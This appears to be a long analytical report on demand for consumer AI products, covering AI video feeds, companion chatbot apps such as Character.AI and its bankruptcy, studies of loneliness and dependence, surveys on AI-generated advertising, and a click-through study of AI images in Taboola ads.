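Meta launched Vibes, a similar feed of AI videos, in its Meta AI app the same month as Sora. Nelson estimates that Vibes brought the app 2.6 million extra downloads in 28 days. By mid-December the app had 4.2 million daily users and 26.6 million monthly users, according to Moore and Moore, and was growing mainly outside the United States.

That is several times Sora's audience, but the app also contains Meta's chatbot, so the figure includes people who use the chatbot and never watch a video. To show that Vibes has lasting users, Meta would need to publish how many people watch it each day and how many return after a month or more. Without such figures, there is no good example of a feed made only of AI videos that has kept a large audience.

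Many people watch AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which have about 3 billion and 2 billion monthly users, according to Sacra. But those apps choose most of what their users see. A person who comes across an AI-generated clip in their feed may enjoy it, or may not notice that it is AI, but they didn't go looking for it.

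## Companion apps

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companion apps, which are built for a continuing relationship, from general assistants, which are done once they answer a question. Far fewer people use companion apps than general assistants, but those who do often spend hours on them. Character.AI, the best-known companion app, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 even though its users were spending an average of two hours a day on it.

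### Users, hours and revenue

The best figures available for any companion app come from Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, swore in a court declaration that it had about 12 million monthly users, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). A company looking for a buyer has no reason to understate its audience, so the true number is unlikely to be much higher.

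Larger figures still circulate. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company gives more than 20 million monthly users, and a group of states cited the same number in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The complaint also says over 180 million people visit the website each month, but that figure almost certainly counts visits rather than people. Another court filing gives 163 million, a cumulative count of current and past users.

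The average of two hours a day probably covers only the days on which people use Character.AI. If all 12 million people spent that long on it every day, they would use it for 720 million hours a month. That is 12% of the time Sensor Tower projected for all generative AI apps in early 2026, which seems too much for one app of this size. Two hours is still more than five times the 22 minutes a day that Apptopia estimates for ChatGPT in the United States.

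Evidence on the other apps is weaker. Sacra estimates Replika's users and revenue. 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026) cites a count for Talkie from the ranking site aicpb.com, and DigitalToday reports Sensor Tower's ranking of companion apps by revenue.

| App | Users | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 12m monthly | $5.3m in August 2026 | Rijo |
| Talkie | over 30m monthly, July 2026 | $18.8m in nine months of 2025, with Xingye | 中华网; MiniMax |
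| Chai | not given | in the top two worldwide, early 2026 | DigitalToday |
| Replika | about 2m monthly | $24m to $30m a year | Sacra |
| PolyBuzz | not given | in the top two worldwide, early 2026 | DigitalToday |

Replika earns $12 to $15 a year from each monthly user, and Character.AI was earning about $5 at its August rate. Talkie seems to earn around a dollar, though its user and revenue figures come from different years. Replika relies on subscriptions, which bring in more per person but put off people who won't pay. Among the three apps with a user count, it therefore ranks last by users but first by revenue per user.

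Estimates for the whole category depend on which apps the analyst includes. Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning money in mid-2025 and put their revenue for the first half of the year at $82 million (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* reports that people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times by July 2025, and that the top tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue. Sensor Tower's revenue figure is much higher, at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone (Ma, 2026, *State of AI Apps 2026*).

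Growth probably explains only part of the difference. Sensor Tower found that revenue from companion apps rose by about 30% in that quarter, faster than revenue from any other kind of generative AI app. If revenue had grown that fast in each of the three quarters before March 2026, it would have been about $68 million in the second quarter of 2025. Appfigures' average for that period was $41 million a quarter, so Sensor Tower probably counts more apps. By Sensor Tower's figures, companion apps account for about 8% of consumer spending in generative AI apps.

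### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI lost $8 million to $9 million a month in 2026. It spent $56.1 million on computing power from January to August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. That is about 58 cents a month for each of 12 million users. In August, its best month, the company earned 44 cents per user, so its revenue didn't cover computing, let alone staffing and legal costs.

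*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) calls the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. Character.ai blamed legal costs in part, but said the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is good evidence that long free conversations don't work as a business, at least at 2026 costs, but poor evidence of weak demand, because users were costing the company money by talking so much.

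Few of them paid, however. Character.AI had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024. If it had 20 million monthly users at the time, 0.7% of them paid, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT users the following July. Many Character.AI users were too young to have a bank card, which may explain some of the gap.

Character.AI will close unless someone buys it to keep it running and completes the sale by 17 December 2026. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. A separate proposal would sell the data of 21 million users for $10 million, and 42 state attorneys general oppose it, according to Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026). These offers are for characters and chat records, so they are weak evidence of how much users value the app.

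### The ban on under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from holding open-ended chats with its characters. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited minors to two hours a day and set the full ban for 25 November (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*).

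According to The Decoder, the company's then chief executive said before the ban that it had 20 million monthly users and 80 minutes of use a day, and most users were Generation Z or younger. The October 2026 declaration lists 12 million users and 120 minutes. The number of users therefore seems to have fallen by 40%, while the time each one spent rose by half.

The average could have risen just because light users left. If the 12 million who remained had always averaged 120 minutes, the 8 million who left must have averaged 20. The banned teenagers were probably not all light users, though, so many of those who left may have been adults.

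The 40% fall is only a rough guide to the ban's effect, because adults also had reasons to leave and some teenagers presumably stayed by passing as adults. 404 Media reports that Character.AI filled the app with advertisements, added content filters and age checks, and replaced several AI models that people liked with one that a user called "lobotomized". Rijo also points out that the declaration doesn't say whether the company measured the 12 million before or after the ban.

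Revenue rose. Subscriptions matched their record of $2.8 million a month in August 2026, and advertising grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million. Advertising would probably have grown steeply with or without teenagers, because July 2025 was its first full month. The subscription figure is more useful because it suggests that most paying customers were adults, or that extra marketing brought in enough new ones to replace those the company lost.

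A ban also removes users who still want the product. To measure that remaining demand, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers and see whether they moved to another companion, to ChatGPT, or to nothing. The market figures are consistent with some of them having moved. Companion revenue jumped in the first quarter after the ban, and a newer app called Dootchi, which 中华网 describes as a common substitute for the popular ones, reached 4 million downloads in three months, with strong use in the United States and Latin America. But DigitalToday attributes the growth of Zeta, the fastest-growing app by revenue, to Japan, where an American lawsuit is unlikely to have caused it.

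### Company from a general chatbot

User counts for companion apps exclude people who get company from products made for something else. For example, someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening for a month after a break-up does not appear in any companion app's user count.

Some general chatbots have also added companions. Grok introduced animated characters on 14 July 2025, and its mobile use rose by nearly 40% that month, according to Moore. xAI had released a stronger model, Grok 4, five days earlier, so either release could have caused the rise.

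Rankings can also leave out companion apps on purpose. From October 2026, Moore's list excludes products designed mainly for sexual content, and Moore warns readers not to take this as a fall in demand. The number of companion apps on that list is therefore not comparable with the number on earlier ones.

### From 72% to 9%

Surveys can include people who use ChatGPT for company, but their percentages vary widely. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages that autumn, and its *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 9% used Character.AI. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported what the teenagers used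 chatbots for.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a survey of about 2,000 adults on using AI for emotional support and social interaction. An AP-NORC poll in July 2025 asked American adults about using it for companionship.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers, Common Sense Media | Had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
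| | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | Used one daily | 13% |
| US teenagers, Pew | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| | Used Character.AI | 9% |
| UK adults, AI Security Institute | Used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| | Did so daily | 4% |
| US adults, AP-NORC | Used AI for companionship | 16% |

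Much of the spread comes from how often someone must use a companion app to be counted. Common Sense Media's 72% includes teenagers who tried Character.AI once as well as those who use it every night. Only 13% were daily users, which is the closest of its figures to a measure of habitual use. The British results show a similar drop, from a third of adults over a year to one in 25 daily.

The definition of a companion also matters. Pew found that 64% of teenagers used any chatbot, while 72% told Common Sense Media that they had used a companion. Companions can't be more common than chatbots if every companion is a chatbot. Common Sense Media described companions as digital friends or characters that you can text or talk with, which could cover ChatGPT when a teenager used it for personal conversation. Some respondents may also have thought of a character in a game. Pew named specific products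 and asked about specific purposes, which leaves less room for interpretation but could miss smaller apps.

Adults may also understate their use, because the idea of an artificial friend embarrasses many people. It also attracts enough hostility that vandals have defaced advertisements for a wearable companion. Answers about daily and monthly use are the most useful for estimating regular demand, and they suggest that a sizeable minority of teenagers and a small minority of adults use companion apps regularly.

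### What people type

Records of conversations don't rely on users to remember or admit what they discussed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% as games and role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional in some way, including coaching and counselling. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

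These percentages are much smaller than those in the surveys, but they measure shares of messages rather than people, and a small share of messages can come from a larger share of people. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million a day, or 350 million a week. If each person who wrote about these topics sent ten such messages a week, there would be 35 million of them, or 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

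The topic of a message is also an unreliable sign of companionship. Someone who asks how to apologise to a sister wants advice, but the message counts as one about relationships, while nightly chats about football count as sport even if the user is there for company. Both studies left out minors, who are a large part of the audience for companion apps.

Marc Zao-Sanders (2025) drew on posts in online forums and reached the opposite conclusion. His *Harvard Business Review* article, *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. But people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that shortened an email, so the conversation records are much better evidence of how common each use is.

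In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Only about 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner when writing about it in their own words.

### Loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos online. In a week-long version of the experiment, people again felt less lonely after each day's conversation. The experiments were too short to show whether people would still be less lonely a year later.

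Longer studies have found less benefit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence.

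The researchers didn't control how long each person talked, though, so that result can't show that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may simply talk more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users for comparison, and ChatGPT isn't designed as a companion the way Replika is.

Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing companionship itself in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its users. They found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health after a month of use. Participants kept wanting to talk to the AI even as they enjoyed it less.

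Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who used it for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. This is a correlation from a single survey, and unhappy people have more reason to seek out a companion. Together, the studies suggest that companion apps briefly improve mood, but they don't show that the improvement lasts or whether heavy use makes loneliness worse.

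### Dependence and help

Two hours of use a day is weaker evidence than usual that people value a product highly if they wish they could stop. Someone who talks to a companion until three in the morning, regrets it at work and does the same the next night still raises the app's engagement figures. Kirk and colleagues found that wanting can outlast enjoyment, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

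A companion app can also become harder to leave by replacing the other people a user talks to. If Ana stops calling her friends because the app is easier to talk to, she will depend on it more in six months than she does now. She would count as a fully retained user, even though she might be worse off than if she had never installed the app.

Many users report benefits. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. They were lonelier than most students, and 3% of them, or about 30 people, said that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group and left out people who had stopped using Replika. But compulsive use by other people is not a good reason to dismiss those 30 reports.

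Long hours on companion apps don't prove harm, either. Many people who live alone keep the television on all evening, and we don't usually treat that as an addiction. Without the app, a housebound person with few visitors might spend those hours in silence.

Researchers could test whether heavy users want to spend so much time on companion apps by offering them a free tool that limits daily use and seeing how many accept it and keep it on. They could also pay a random group of users to give up their companion for two months, then compare their loneliness with that of users who kept theirs. If most people refused the limit and felt lonelier without the app, the long hours would be much better evidence that people are glad to have it.

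## Reading surveys about AI-generated advertising

Depending on the survey, between 10% and 63% of people react badly to AI-generated advertising. Pollsters asked different questions of different people. Changing opinion is unlikely to explain the spread, because they published all of these figures in 2026.

### One survey, several answers

The best American survey comes from Gallup and Bentley University, a business school in Massachusetts. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 US adults between 4 and 11 May 2026. The 2024 edition used the Gallup Panel, whose members Gallup recruits by dialling random telephone numbers and sampling addresses, according to PR Newswire. Most online polls rely on volunteers. A random sample of 3,270 has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but more for any one age group.

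Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* gives the results.

| What Gallup asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeing advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made | 79% had |
| Businesses using AI to create advertisements | 49% negative, 32% neutral, 19% positive |
| AI for brainstorming and early drafts, clearly disclosed | 75% acceptable |
| AI for the final text, images or video | 53% acceptable |
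| AI-made people or voices, even if clearly disclosed | 62% unacceptable |

Americans surveyed in one week were more than twice as likely to dislike AI-generated advertising as to like it, but most of the same people accepted it. An editor could truthfully report either result.

The answers are less contradictory than they look. The general question in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) was "How do you feel about businesses using artificial intelligence to create ads?", which leaves people to imagine what the AI is doing. Someone who pictures a synthetic actor may answer "somewhat negative" and then accept AI for a first draft. Since 49% were negative and 75% accepted drafts, at least 24% of adults, or about half of those who were negative, must have done both.

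The 79% figure measures how many people suspect they have seen AI-generated advertising, not how many actually have. People may mistake a heavily retouched photograph for AI and miss a synthetic one that looks real. The 75% acceptance of AI drafts depends on disclosure, but many real advertisements carry no label. Acceptance might be lower if businesses didn't disclose the drafts.

### Age and party

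Young adults are the most hostile to AI-generated advertising. Gallup found that 66% of adults under 30 viewed it negatively. The share was 51% among people between 30 and 44 and lowest, at 38%, among those between 45 and 59, but it was 46% among people of 60 or over.

Even so, most young adults don't reject every use of AI in ads. EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope* (2026) reports that 31% of them found AI unacceptable for early drafts, 60% for final content and 73% for generating people or voices.

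Marco Marabelli, a professor at Bentley, suggests that young people are more negative about AI advertising because they fear for their future jobs and worry about the electricity and water that data centres use. EMARKETER points to the deepfakes and misinformation they see on social media. A general expectation of job losses can't be the whole reason. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 84% of adults aged 45 to 59 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, compared with 75% of those under 30, yet the older group was the least negative about AI in advertising. Young people's fear for their own first job could still matter.

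Opinion also differs by party. Gallup found that 59% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 36% of Republicans were negative, although majorities of all three groups objected to AI-made people and voices. Young Americans lean Democratic, so the age and party gaps probably overlap. Separating them would require figures for each age group within each party.

### Preferring, trusting and buying

Gallup asked how people feel. Other pollsters asked what they would do, and got larger numbers.

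In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 1,539 consumers, half preferred brands that avoid generative AI. Many of the other half may not have cared either way, so they didn't necessarily welcome AI in advertising.

Some of this dislike is of advertising in general, not of AI. In a later release, Gartner (2026) reported that 81% of consumers try to tune out advertisements of any kind, and 52% take steps to block them, such as paying for an ad-free version. A pollster could isolate the effect of AI by asking a random half of the sample about "ads" and the other half about "ads made with AI". If 40% were negative about the first and 49% about the second, AI would account for only nine of the 49 points.

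The most negative figures come from a survey by the Harris Poll with the 4As, a trade association of American advertising agencies, and the advertising technology company Infillion. Marketing Brew (2026) reported that 63% of consumers would be "less likely to purchase from a brand that uses AI-generated ads". In addition, 73% would be less likely to trust an ad they suspected was AI-made, and 78% thought AI makes ads feel less authentic.

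Some of the survey's wording makes a critical answer easy. For example, 65% said they would love it if brands never mentioned "meaningless AI marketing" again, but few people would be likely to defend marketing described as meaningless. The sponsors presented the results under the title *I Never Asked for This* (2026), with a subtitle about "uninvited AI". The question about purchases is more neutral, but it measures only whether people would be "less likely" to buy, which could mean anything from a slight hesitation to a boycott.

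### What advertisers believe

Two industry studies compare consumers' views with what advertising professionals believe about them, and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association for digital advertising, and the research firm Sonata Insights surveyed 104 American advertising executives and 505 consumers aged 16 to 43 between October 2025 and January 2026. IAB (2026) reported that 82% of the executives believed young consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, but only 45% of the consumers felt that way.

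News accounts disagree about whether executives overestimated or underestimated young consumers' hostility to AI advertising. Tubefilter's *An AI “perception gap” is separating consumers from brands* (2026) matches the IAB's own account, in which executives were too optimistic. Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* has a correct headline, but its text reverses the finding by describing young consumers as "considerably less hostile" than executives assumed.

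The second study, *AI in TV Advertising* (2026), is by FreeWheel, which sells technology for television advertising and is owned by the American media company Comcast. The study found that 48% of 226 people who buy advertising space and 39% of 50 who sell it assumed that viewers find AI-generated advertisements off-putting, but only 10% of nearly 2,500 viewers disliked the ones they saw. FreeWheel concluded that the industry was too pessimistic.

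Both studies mistakenly subtract a share of consumers from a share of professionals. FreeWheel's 48% is the share of buyers who agree that AI-generated advertisements put viewers off. PPC Land treated it as an estimate of how many viewers would be bothered, but a buyer who thinks that one viewer in ten dislikes these advertisements could still agree that they put viewers off.

The same problem affects the IAB's 37-point gap. In its sample, 45% of young consumers were positive, while 39% of Gen Z and 20% of millennials were negative, so an executive who said that young consumers felt positive was right about the balance of opinion. If all 104 executives had said so, the gap would have grown to 55 points, even though more of them would have been right. It would be better to ask each executive to estimate the percentage of consumers who are positive and compare the average estimate with 45%.

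The 10% in FreeWheel's study is much lower than the figures elsewhere because its viewers judged advertisements they had seen. The company says that viewers often prefer the AI ones without knowing how they were made. In the same month, the research firm Hub asked 3,000 Americans about the *idea* of commercials or trailers generated by AI, and over a third were negative, according to TV Technology's *Study*. A person can enjoy a commercial and still dislike how the company made it, especially if they find out afterwards.

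The IAB has good evidence that professionals feel differently from their audience, because it asked both groups to describe brands that use AI. Among consumers, 20% chose "manipulative" and 16% chose "unethical", compared with 10% and 7% of executives. Familiarity may partly explain the gap. Agile Brand Guide's *IAB and Sonata* reports that 83% of the executives were using AI in creative work, up from 60% in 2024. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* argues that people who work in communications can overlook hostility to AI because their colleagues all use it.

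### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is thinner. The design company Canva and the Harris Poll surveyed 3,547 consumers in seven countries. TechIntelPro (2026) reports that 70% of them thought AI-generated advertisements were "missing their soul" and 65% found them "so obvious it's laughable". People may agree with vivid phrases like these more readily than with a plain statement such as "I dislike them".

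*How do consumers feel about AI advertising and marketing?*, an article by the marketing agency Globe Runner, describes a YouGov study in 17 countries. Consumers were generally more apprehensive than confident about brands replacing human elements of advertising with AI, which is similar to Gallup's result on people and voices.

These surveys suggest that unease about AI-generated advertising isn't limited to the United States. But they are a poor measure of how strong it is in any one country, because averaging responses across countries hides the differences between them. If 80% of people in one country and 40% in another disliked these ads, equal samples from each would average 60%, which is 20 points off for both countries.

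### Five checks on a poll

A reader who comes across a new figure can learn most of what matters from five questions.

1. **Who paid for it?** A sponsor's interest doesn't make a result false, but it often decides which result reaches the headline. The IAB, whose members sell advertising, reported that clear disclosure would raise or not affect the chance of a purchase for 73% of young consumers. Agile Brand Guide gives the parts as 36% more likely to buy and 37% unaffected. The same answers show that 64% would not be more likely to buy. Sponsors can also publish results that seem to hurt them. Canva sells AI design tools, yet it released the figure about missing souls.

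2. **Who answered?** Gallup found that 51% of Americans aged 30 to 44 were negative. The IAB's figure for millennials, whom it defines as aged 28 to 43, was 20%. The two groups are almost the same age, and the surveys were only months apart. But the IAB surveyed only people who engage with advertisements, which probably left out many of those who dislike them most. Size matters as well. Gartner (2026) found that 49% of consumers thought generative AI had made content worse, but it asked only 307 people, so the margin of error is nearly six points. It gave a figure of 57% for Gen Z and millennials, who are only part of those 307. Axios placed that 57% directly after the result from Gartner's October survey, and a reader could easily take them for one poll.

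3. **What exactly did the question ask?** "AI ads" can mean several things. Johnson (2026), in *I’m one of America’s top pollsters and I’ve got a warning*, tells AI companies that customers aren't sold on ads, and begins with the ones that OpenAI puts inside ChatGPT. It also helps if the pollster asked about something familiar for comparison. More than half of the IAB's consumers wanted brands to disclose fully AI-generated advertisements, but PPC Land reports that 23% wanted them to disclose stock photographs too.

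4. **Could people choose a neutral answer?** Gallup offered "neither", and 32% took it. Suppose it had forced them to choose, and they had split in the same proportions as everyone else. Negative answers would have risen from 49% to 72% without anyone changing their mind.

5. **Did the answer cost anything?** In Gartner's and Harris's surveys, it didn't. Questions like these produce the most dramatic numbers and are the hardest to interpret.

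### What "63% less likely to buy" means

People tend to overstate what they would do when they don't have to follow through, which economists call hypothetical bias. For example, someone may say they would pay extra for fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheaper jar. They may have answered sincerely, because they were thinking about fairness when they took the survey, but in the shop they are also thinking about the price, the taste and how much time they have.

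The Harris Poll (2026) summarised its results with the advice that mentioning AI "can cost you the sale". That is possible, but the survey doesn't show how many sales would be lost.

Suppose a shampoo brand has 1,000 regular customers, each with a 40% chance of buying a bottle each month, so it sells about 400 bottles a month. The brand then runs an AI-generated commercial, and 630 customers tell a pollster that they are less likely to buy. If the other 370 buy as often as before, any change in sales depends on whether the 630 actually buy less, and by how much.

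| What the 630 customers do | Bottles sold | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Buy as often as before | 400 | none |
| One in five buys 10% less often | 395 | −1% |
| All buy 10% less often | 375 | −6% |
| All buy half as often | 274 | −32% |
| All stop buying | 148 | −63% |

Every row except the first is consistent with some or all of the 630 customers having told the truth. The first could also occur if they meant what they said but forgot about it in the shop. The 63% survey result corresponds to a 63% loss only in the last row.

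The real effect also depends on whether customers notice or hear that the commercial is AI-made, and whether they have an acceptable alternative, neither of which the question covered. If every shampoo brand used AI in its commercials, a customer who refused to buy from any of them would have to stop buying shampoo.

The remaining 370 might not carry on as before, either. In the IAB's study, 36% of young consumers said they would be *more* likely to buy if they knew AI had made the advertisement, so no more than 27% can have said less likely. That is less than half of Harris's 63%. Both figures are hypothetical, and we can't tell which is nearer to what the whole public would do, because the IAB's sample was younger and more interested in advertisements, and its survey offered "no difference" as an answer.

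Asking about past behaviour is slightly better than asking about intentions. The organisers of Harris's event cited earlier research in which one in three consumers said they had disengaged from a brand that seemed too focused on AI. That is about half the share who say they would be less likely to buy, though the questions differ. Answers about past behaviour still rely on memory, and "disengaged" could mean anything from unfollowing an account to cancelling a contract.

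Surveys could also understate the damage. Someone may lose interest in a brand because its commercials have become dull, without suspecting AI, and no question about AI would reveal that. Measuring the loss requires comparing what people click on or buy after seeing different advertisements.

### Has opinion worsened?

Surveys that ask different questions don't establish a trend. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that in March 2025 fewer than 25% of adults said that noticing AI made them dislike an advertisement more. Gallup's figure for May 2026 was 49%, but Gallup asked about a business practice rather than reactions to advertisements people had noticed. The two figures therefore don't show that dislike doubled in 14 months.

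The IAB study found that 39% of Gen Z and 20% of millennials in the same survey felt negative about AI advertising. PPC Land's headline presented this gap between generations as a 19-point plunge in Gen Z's trust. The figures usually quoted from the IAB's 2024 survey can't show whether Gen Z became more negative, because they measure trust in the company instead. In that survey, 32% of Gen Z said they would trust a company less for using an AI-generated advertisement, according to EMARKETER's *Younger generations are more drawn to visual quality in AI ads*.

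The IAB repeated its comparison of executives and consumers, and the gap between them grew from 32 to 37 points. The first survey included 75 executives and 300 consumers, and the second included 104 and 505, so the margin of error on that change is roughly 14 points and the increase could easily be chance. Even if the increase is real, executives may have become more optimistic while consumers' views stayed the same.

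The clearest repeated survey question about advertising itself comes from the polling company Ipsos, and the answers did not become less favorable to AI. In July 2025 and July 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked Americans whom they would trust to create advertising content, and let them choose more than one answer. The share who trusted AI rose from 24% to 31%. Trust in humans barely moved, from 43% to 44%, and trust in humans using AI stayed at 37%. The survey covered 11 tasks, ranging from planning holidays to controlling air traffic, and more people trusted AI with advertising than with any other task.

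The rise in the Ipsos survey is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. Ipsos surveyed 1,085 people online without drawing a random sample, and the margin of error on the change is about seven points, the same size as the rise. People may also trust AI with advertising because a bad advertisement does little harm, which doesn't mean they want to watch AI-generated ones. Still, the survey would probably have shown a large fall in acceptance over that year.

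Opinion of AI in general got worse. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30, the share reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. The share of them who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

Young adults may well have turned against AI-generated advertising at the same time, but polls haven't yet shown this. Gallup presented its advertising results as new in 2026. If it repeats the question in 2027, the answers will test this much better than any comparison available now.

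## Experiments on AI-generated advertising

In a study covering nearly 370 million views of real advertisements, people clicked on AI-generated images about as often as on human-made ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict polls in which half of Americans dislike AI-generated advertising, because viewers weren't told which images came from AI, and most of the AI images didn't look obviously artificial. Experiments that do tell people have produced conflicting results.

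### Sibling advertisements on Taboola

The American company Taboola places advertisements on news websites such as MSN and USA Today. Each one is a picture with a caption, such as "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion 2. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann, Netzer and Zhang, 2025) studied the company's records from June to August 2023. A version dated December 2025 adds Ziqian Ding as an author.

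The records cover 305,121 advertisements and more than 16 billion impressions (single showings of an advertisement). Comparing all the AI images with all the others would be misleading, because advertisers chose when to use the tool. Only about 6% of them tried it. If gazebo sellers used it, banks didn't, and people clicked more on advertisements for gazebos, AI images would seem to work well even if the pictures made no difference. An advertiser might also use the tool only for its best or worst products. Successful advertisements also count more heavily in the data, because advertisers run them for longer.

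The researchers avoided much of this problem by using "sibling ads", the different versions of an advertisement that advertisers often upload to find out which does best. Siblings come from the same advertiser and campaign, promote the same product and lead to the same web page. The researchers kept groups of siblings that advertisers had created on the same day and that included both AI-generated and human-made images. They stopped counting clicks for a whole group as soon as any ad in it stopped running.

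This left 4,633 advertisements in 1,186 comparisons, from 202 advertisers. The average comparison had about four advertisements, one of them with an AI image, so some reports are wrong to describe 4,633 *pairs*. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) correctly gives the total as 4,633 sibling ads.

The method is not a true experiment because Taboola's software determined who saw each sibling, and it could have shown the AI version to people who click more. This is probably a small problem, since the researchers got similar results from the first few days of each campaign, when the software had little data on how an advertisement was doing. They also couldn't detect AI images that advertisers had made elsewhere and uploaded as their own, though people at Taboola told them this was rare.

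### Why the raw advantage disappears

Within these comparisons, the AI images had a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.76%, which is 17% higher than the 0.65% for human-made images. With so many impressions, that difference can't be chance. But the lead disappeared when the researchers compared each AI image only with its own siblings. The estimated effect of an AI image was then −0.073 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.069.

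The odds of a click are the number of impressions with a click divided by the number without one. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −0.073 gives an odds ratio of 0.93, so the odds of a click on an AI image were 0.93 times those for a human-made sibling. Because clicks are rare, this is almost the same as a 7% lower CTR. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.209 to 0.063, which converts to odds ratios of 0.81 to 1.06. This corresponds to a CTR between about 19% lower and 6% higher for the AI images. The result is consistent with no difference, but not with a 17% lead.

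A raw lead like this can arise when AI images appear more often in campaigns that get many clicks anyway. In the invented example below, the AI images do 5% worse than the human-made ones in both campaigns.

| Campaign | AI impressions | AI CTR | Human impressions | Human CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebos | 3m | 0.95% | 1m | 1.00% |
| Laptops | 1m | 0.475% | 3m | 0.50% |
| Both together | 4m | 0.83% | 4m | 0.63% |

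Added together, the AI images seem to do 33% *better*, because three-quarters of their impressions were for gazebos. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Real campaigns differ by more than this. *AI in disguise*, Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues' slides on the study, shows four pairs of sibling ads with click-through rates ranging from 0.46% to 1.98%. The two ads in each pair differed by at most 0.33 percentage points. The product and audience evidently mattered much more than whether a person or AI had made the image.

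### Images that don't look AI-made

The researchers then asked whether it matters that an image *looks* AI-generated. They paid five people online to rate each of the 1,751 different images in the comparisons, on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". By these ratings, 41% of the AI images looked likely or definitely AI-generated, as did 25% of the human-made ones.

Human-made images were far more common, so most of the images that looked AI-generated to the raters (about 320 of roughly 510) were made by people. This is a good reason to be careful with polls that ask how often people have seen AI-generated advertisements.

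The AI images that passed as human-made did well. The table compares clicks on an AI image with clicks on a human-made image that had the same rating, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| How the image looked to raters | Share of AI images | Estimated clicks on the AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 6% | 33% more |
| Likely human-made | 41% | 17% more |
| Not sure | 12% | 3% more |
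| Likely AI-generated | 33% | 10% fewer |
| Definitely AI-generated | 8% | 21% fewer |

The 33% in the first row has a confidence interval of about 10% to 62%, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The advantage also applies to only one AI image in 17.

People may avoid clicking on ads because they suspect the images are AI-generated, but the researchers couldn't assign suspicion at random. A picture of a woman with six fingers looks like AI and is also a bad picture, so someone might scroll past it without thinking about how the advertiser made it. The researchers adjusted for features such as colour, sharpness and the size of faces, but no list of features can capture everything that makes a picture unappealing. Human-made images that looked like AI also had a lower raw CTR than other human-made images (0.55% against 0.67%), which could be due to mistaken suspicion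 or poor design.

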